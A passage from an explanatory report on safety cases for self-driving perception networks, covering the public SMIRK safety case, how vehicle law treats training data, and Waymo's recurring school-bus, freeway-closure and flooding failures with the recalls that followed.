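People who had not worked on the network created a separate verification set, with extra images of extreme conditions. The selected network scored above 0.90 only up to half of the maximum artificial haze, so it did not meet the requirement over the whole range. Hawkins suggests that the team might respond to such a finding by allowing the vehicle to operate only up to a certain level of fog. This is a good use of a test result, because the safety case then covers only the conditions that the evidence supports. But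 both the haze in the test and the fog added to the training data were artificial, so the limit for real fog could be lower.

### SMIRK, a complete public safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one, released with the software and 185 GB of data. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Its safety case follows Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a University of York method with six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The stages together produce 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence.

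The ODD is kept as simple as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. When radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a person. A second network then rejects images unlike the training data, to prevent braking for something harmless.

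#### Requirements

The team considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily. It judged that a driver could still brake for a missed pedestrian but could do nothing about unnecessary braking. It therefore allowed the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but to make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images. A robotaxi has no driver to brake after a miss, so the reasoning behind these limits does not apply to it.

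The required accuracy of 93% within 80 metres came from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team then checked that this figure was feasible and worked in system tests. This justification is weaker than deriving the figure from an acceptable accident rate, because it shows that the network can achieve 93% without establishing how accurate the vehicle needs it to be.

Another rule requires that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the network miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. A network that misses 7% of frames independently would miss two or more in about 4% of sequences, but the rule allows only 1%. To comply, it could miss no more than about 3.3% of frames. The sequence rule is therefore stricter, and it is also more relevant to braking.

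#### Data and results

The four groups of data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For example, the data must include pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and bounding boxes must be no more than 10% larger than necessary. The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures, and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. It trained the network on three of the figures, used two for internal tests and kept three, including the only child, for final verification by engineers from another company.

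Keeping whole figures apart is a much better safeguard than splitting frames at random. But three figures are a very small sample of human appearance, however many scenes they appear in. The simulator's catalogue also had no girls or female road workers, so the team could not fully meet its aim of fairness by age and gender.

The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios for the system tests from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. It also planned to repeat the scenarios with small random changes. Four of the 25 used a pedestrian figure from the training data. Even if a system passed all 25 and they were a random sample of its driving, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 11%.

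The network that rejected unfamiliar images gave highly unreliable results at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. Some apparent false detections were harmless because there was a pedestrian and only the size of the box was wrong, so the car would have been right to brake. These cases support testing the whole system as well as individual images.

Borg and colleagues conclude that they have provided sufficient evidence for the network in this ODD. They also say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and that simulated data especially limit the value of the negative examples, the objects the system should not brake for. Testing with cones and cubes reveals little about how the system would respond to plastic bags, shadows or deer. The project took two years and produced a large safety case for one pedestrian on an empty road in daylight, so a safety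 case for a city at night would probably take much more work.

### What the law requires

Few laws specifically address the training data of a driving network. The EU AI Act comes closest. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test sets of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. But Article 2 exempts from most of the Act products covered by certain other EU laws, including those on vehicle type approval. Article 10 therefore does not apply directly to the detector in a type-approved car. Instead, Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components.

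Vehicle law mostly asks for a safe system and leaves the manufacturer to show how the data contribute to it:

| Jurisdiction | Legal position | What it means for data |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations (UNECE) | A working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, for a vote in June. An adopted text could take effect around January 2027 at the earliest | The draft calls for a safety case and an audited safety management system, but sets no size for datasets |
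| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 already allows type approval of fully automated vehicles | Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and management, which can include its data |
| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and states decide on permits for driverless services | No federal vehicle safety standard covers training data. Manufacturers have to report certain crashes |
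| United Kingdom | The Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 | Vehicles must meet a standard based on careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not prescribe datasets |
| China | The industry ministry approves models through a pilot programme and issued the first permits for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions, in December 2025 | Approval concerns the vehicle and its manufacturer, with no general minimum for training data |

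ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They can still matter, because an authority reviewing a safety case needs some idea of what a competent one contains.

A legal minimum number of images would be easy to enforce but, like the 2,200 frames, would provide little evidence of safety. Requiring a safety case is more useful if the authority has access to the data behind the argument and people who can challenge it.

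### Can good process make up for missing statistics?

The main objection to this approach is that evidence about how a team handled its data does not establish an upper limit on the network's failure rate. A team can train its annotators, trace every requirement and keep its test streets separate, and the detector may still miss 3% of people after dark. Networks trained on the same data in the same way would have the same record of good practice, but D'Amour and colleagues found that such networks could behave quite differently under difficult conditions.

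Supporters of safety cases can reply that statistics alone are not enough either. The robotaxi company would need 30 million km of night driving to support its limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters, and would have to start again after retraining the detector. Statistical evidence about deaths would require hundreds of millions of miles. A company that waited for such evidence could never release a first version.

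Both points are correct, but the reply does not answer the objection. The difficulty of measuring a low failure rate is no reason to believe that the rate is low. Process evidence can support the assumptions behind a measurement. A test of 300 encounters without a miss shows a miss rate below 1% only if the encounters are independent, the labels are right, the test camera matches the vehicle's, and the mix of scenes resembles what the vehicle will encounter in service. Several of the nine dataset properties correspond directly to these assumptions. Evidence for them makes the 1% figure credible but doesn't show that the miss rate is below 0.01%.

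To claim a lower rate than the test supports, the team has to argue that its methods usually produce safe networks. It could base this on its own record. Suppose it has released 29 earlier versions developed in the same way, and later driving showed that each had met its limit. The team could then be 95% confident that at least 90% of versions developed this way meet their limits. That would justify the kind of initial confidence that can reduce testing to about a quarter. But the team would need a great deal of driving to confirm that all 29 had met their limits, and a major change of architecture would make the record much less relevant.

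A company releasing its first detector has no such record. Its safety case should present the 1% limit as measured and any lower figure as a judgement, with reasons. The company can reduce how much depends on that judgement by starting with fewer vehicles, lower speeds or better-lit streets.

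## Finding and repairing data gaps after deployment

Once a service is running, its developer can learn from its failures on the road. Engineers detect a failure, search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, label them, retrain the network, test it, release it, and check that the failure has stopped. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the fleet may then keep making a mistake that its developer believed it had fixed. This happened to Waymo in 2025 and 2026 with stopped school buses, and apparently also with closed freeway lanes.

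### How the school-bus failures came to light

US drivers must stop for a school bus when it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a folding arm to signal that children are getting on or off. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a media report. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same before.

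The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. Travis Pickford of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that no bus driver had reported a Waymo car (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026).

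Waymo's own monitoring also detected the problem. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too early. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events.

Failures like these are harder to detect than crashes. If the software does not recognise the stop arm, it has no reason to mark the recording for review. A company can estimate how many incidents it has missed by comparing its own list with an independent one. If its monitoring finds *n*<sub>1</sub> incidents in a city, the school district's cameras find *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

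$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The share of the district's incidents that the company also found, *m*/*n*<sub>2</sub>, estimates the share of all incidents that the company found. If one list has 30 incidents, the other has 20, and 12 are on both, the estimated total is about 50. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 are on neither. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to find the same conspicuous incidents.

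### From one incident to a training set

Engineers then need more scenes of the same kind, including ones in which the car behaved correctly. They can search the fleet's recordings for stopped school buses that the software detected, but this would miss any bus that the software mistook for a lorry, which may be exactly the kind of example needed for retraining. Matching the times and positions of the district's buses with those of the cars would find these encounters too. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, so the district could also supply a second view of many encounters.

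An annotator labelling the bus has to look at several frames to tell whether a flashing light is active, because the light is dark in some of them. The right action also depends on the road, since in most states oncoming drivers don't have to stop if a barrier or median separates them from the bus. Human driving is an unreliable guide. Austin's district still records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and a planner that imitated those drivers would learn to pass illegally.

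In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. Waymo brought two cars. A spokesperson told The Independent that the company and the district had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". This is a sensible way to fill a specific gap, such as a type of warning light with few examples. But two cars recording ten frames a second for four hours would produce 288,000 frames from each camera position, all of the same seven buses in the same place. A car park also lacks the side streets, parked vans and passing traffic that can hide a bus's signals.

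The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that there were two or three more violations after the session. Waymo has not said whether or when it released software trained on the recordings, so these violations do not show that the recordings were useless.

### What the November update changed

Waymo attributed the first failures to a driving rule combined with a software change, and did not mention a shortage of school-bus images. Its cars had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After this change, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes treated itself as blocking the bus and drove on.

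The rule had caused no such problem before, so an improvement to one part of the system apparently exposed a weakness in another. Retraining can cause similar problems, but Waymo has not said whether the new prediction method involved new data, a new network or both. The fix, which engineers could make without new images, stopped the cars from prioritizing moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

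This explanation may not cover every incident. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's count starts in August and Atlanta's in May, before the August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo also gave a different reason for the Atlanta incident that led to the investigation. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports the company's statement that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. More training images would not make hidden signals visible, although they might teach the car to wait when it cannot see them.

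Waymo decided on 30 October to release the software fix outside its normal schedule. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November. The company reports that it validated the update successfully but does not say how many bus encounters it tested. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, but the recall installed no new software because they all already had the update.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, believing the update was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

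### Did the failures stop?

On 20 November 2025 the district wrote that five violations had occurred since Waymo announced the update in a letter of 5 November. Some cars did not receive the update until 17 November, so the old software may have caused some of these violations. However, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* dates all five to after 17 November. Settling this requires knowing which software version each car was running at the time. NHTSA investigators requested this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

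No such doubt applies to the violations of January 2026. In one, on 19 January, a car drove past an extended stop arm while children waited to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the recall update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will also investigate what caused these later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed, and it is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

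The failures therefore continued, but they may have become rarer. About nine weeks passed between the August release reaching most of the fleet and the update, and almost 51 weeks between the update and the query. If, for example, NHTSA had identified 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, most would have come after the update, but the number per week would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. School holidays would lower the second figure and fleet growth would raise it, whether or not the software improved. The fairest measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many such encounters each vehicle has had, but neither has published the answer.

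Waymo says that its cars behave significantly better around school buses than they did and that it has received no citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, since Austin had the cameras to catch violations. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera, someone to review the video and an authority willing to issue a ticket, so a lack of citations means little in a city without bus cameras. Even a complete record would have to cover about 30,000 encounters without a failure to support the claim that the cars fail in at most one encounter in 10,000.

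Pickford complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that the cars "were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A ticket does not change how a robotaxi drives until engineers release new software. Cars with the same software share its weaknesses, so one unrepaired fault can produce violations in several cities. But a successful repair reaches every car within days.

### When a remote worker gives the wrong answer

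When a Waymo car's software is uncertain about a scene, it can request advice from a person at a remote centre. Wrong advice contributed to a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car coming towards a stopped school bus in clear daylight was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus had its lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the worker replied.

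According to the NTSB's preliminary account, which does not yet give a probable cause, the car correctly stopped for the signals and moved only after a person gave it wrong information. A count of violations after the update would not distinguish this from a failure of the neural network.

Human errors also limit what retraining can achieve. Let *a* be the share of bus encounters in which the car asks for help, *h* the chance that the answer leads to a violation, and *e* the car's failure rate when it decides alone. Then

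$$P(\text{violation})=(1-a)\,e+a\,h$$

Suppose a car refers 10% of encounters to remote workers, one in 100 of their answers leads to a violation, and the car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters it handles alone. The total is 1.9 violations per 1,000 encounters. If retraining halves the car's own failure rate, the total falls only to 1.45, because remote workers' answers still cause 1.0 of them. The company would then gain more from better staff training, clearer video, or a rule that the car remains stopped until a second person confirms the answer.

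Missing data could still be part of the cause. If the car requested help because its network had been trained on too few buses of that kind, more examples might have made the request unnecessary, but they would not have if the software requests help at every stopped bus. The NTSB has not said which is true, or what the worker could see on the screen.

A wrong answer can also affect the next version of the network. If a company saved remote workers' answers as labels, training on this recording would lead the network to classify the flashing lights as inactive. It is not publicly known whether Waymo does this, but any company that does needs someone to check the answers first.

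### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles.

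In the amended recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars may have entered freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. More labelled examples of construction zones in the training data could help with recognition, but they would do little for a car that recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else.

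All 13 entries took place on three days. If all the cars on a given day entered the same closure, engineers had as few as three independent scenes to learn from. Such clusters also suggest a faster remedy than retraining. Once one car has entered a closure, the company can direct the others away from it.

The June remedy combined several of these approaches. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and expanded what remote workers could do. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

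By November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was concerned about further incidents. Three Waymo cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways, Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered freeway driving: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

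Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, after cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports 11 entries into closed lanes and no final remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. Waymo says this problem arises in unusual circumstances and has caused no reported collisions or injuries.

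The new recall alone does not prove that the June update failed. A lane can be closed without visible construction, so some of the 11 entries may involve scenes that the update did not address. The Burlingame incidents are stronger evidence that it failed, because the DMV described them as entries into construction zones. Either the update missed some of the scenes it was meant for, or engineers had defined those scenes too narrowly. Koopman's argument concerns how many related situations each fix removes, and this round of repairs evidently removed too few.

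### Which of these failures were data gaps?

Waymo made one more recall in this period, covering 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, but still drove into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an interim remedy that uses weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding is likely. The company removed the condition from the operational design domain (ODD) instead of adding data for it, and could do so the same day.

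Public records support a shortage of training data as the cause more strongly for some of these failures than for others:

| Failure | What the record gives as the cause | Would more training data help? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | A new prediction method combined with a rule against blocking priority vehicles | Possibly with the predictions, but not with the rule |
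| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker's wrong answer, with the investigation still open | Only if the car would then not need to ask |
| Other school-bus incidents after the update | No public cause | Unknown |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise closure signs | Probably, though a current list of closures would also help |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Only with recognition |
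| Flooded road, April 2026 | The car detected the water but did not stop | Not with detection, but perhaps with judging whether the road is passable |

The Phoenix ramp case is the strongest evidence for a data gap, but Waymo does not say how many closure signs its training data contained. As with a missed pedestrian, the cause could also be poor labels or an unclear image. Only retraining with more closure signs, and changing nothing else, would show whether a lack of data was the cause.

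These failures are also poor examples of the long tail, since school buses and roadworks are in every American driver's handbook and should be on any list of driving conditions. The difficulty came from combinations of conditions, such as a bus seen from a side street, and from how the parts of the system responded to them.

### A good average and a repeated failure

While these failures recurred, Waymo's cars continued to have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the company's own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. An earlier comparison, after about 100 million miles, showed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). When The Independent asked about the school buses, Waymo answered that its cars had one twelfth as many pedestrian-injury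 crashes as human drivers.

A fleet can have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses illegally, because these passes rarely lead to crashes and make up a tiny part of all driving. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and has two injury crashes, where human drivers would have eight. It also illegally passes two stopped school buses a week, and one such pass in 1,000 injures a child. These passes would add 0.002 injury crashes a week, or 0.1% of the fleet's total. Even if one pass in ten injured a child, the total would rise by 10%, and the fleet would still look far safer than human drivers.

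The crash record therefore reveals almost nothing about how dangerous the passes are. Waymo reports no collisions from the behaviour it recalled, but 12 cited passes without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to 22% per pass. The real risk is probably much lower, since the cars can still detect and brake for a child in front of them. (In January 2026 a Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, which federal agencies are investigating separately.)

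Waymo also argues that its driving around school buses should be compared with that of human drivers. Its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall. Austin's 7,000 violations a year show that human drivers are a low standard, but Waymo's filing gives no violation rate for human drivers or its own vehicles. A comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered.

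In their 2024 paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen argue that a lower overall risk than human drivers is not sufficient, and that developers also have to consider whether a vehicle drives negligently, breaks traffic laws or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Children at a bus stop, for example, gain little from a reduction in crashes elsewhere if the same cars don't reliably stop for them.

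Waymo's crash record is a good reason to keep the service running, because replacing its trips with human driving could cause more injuries overall. It is a much weaker reason to keep operating the same way around school buses. Waymo kept its cars off freeways and flood-prone roads while it worked on repairs, but it refused to suspend service in Austin during school travel hours. It could have avoided streets with school-bus stops during those hours and kept most of the service running.
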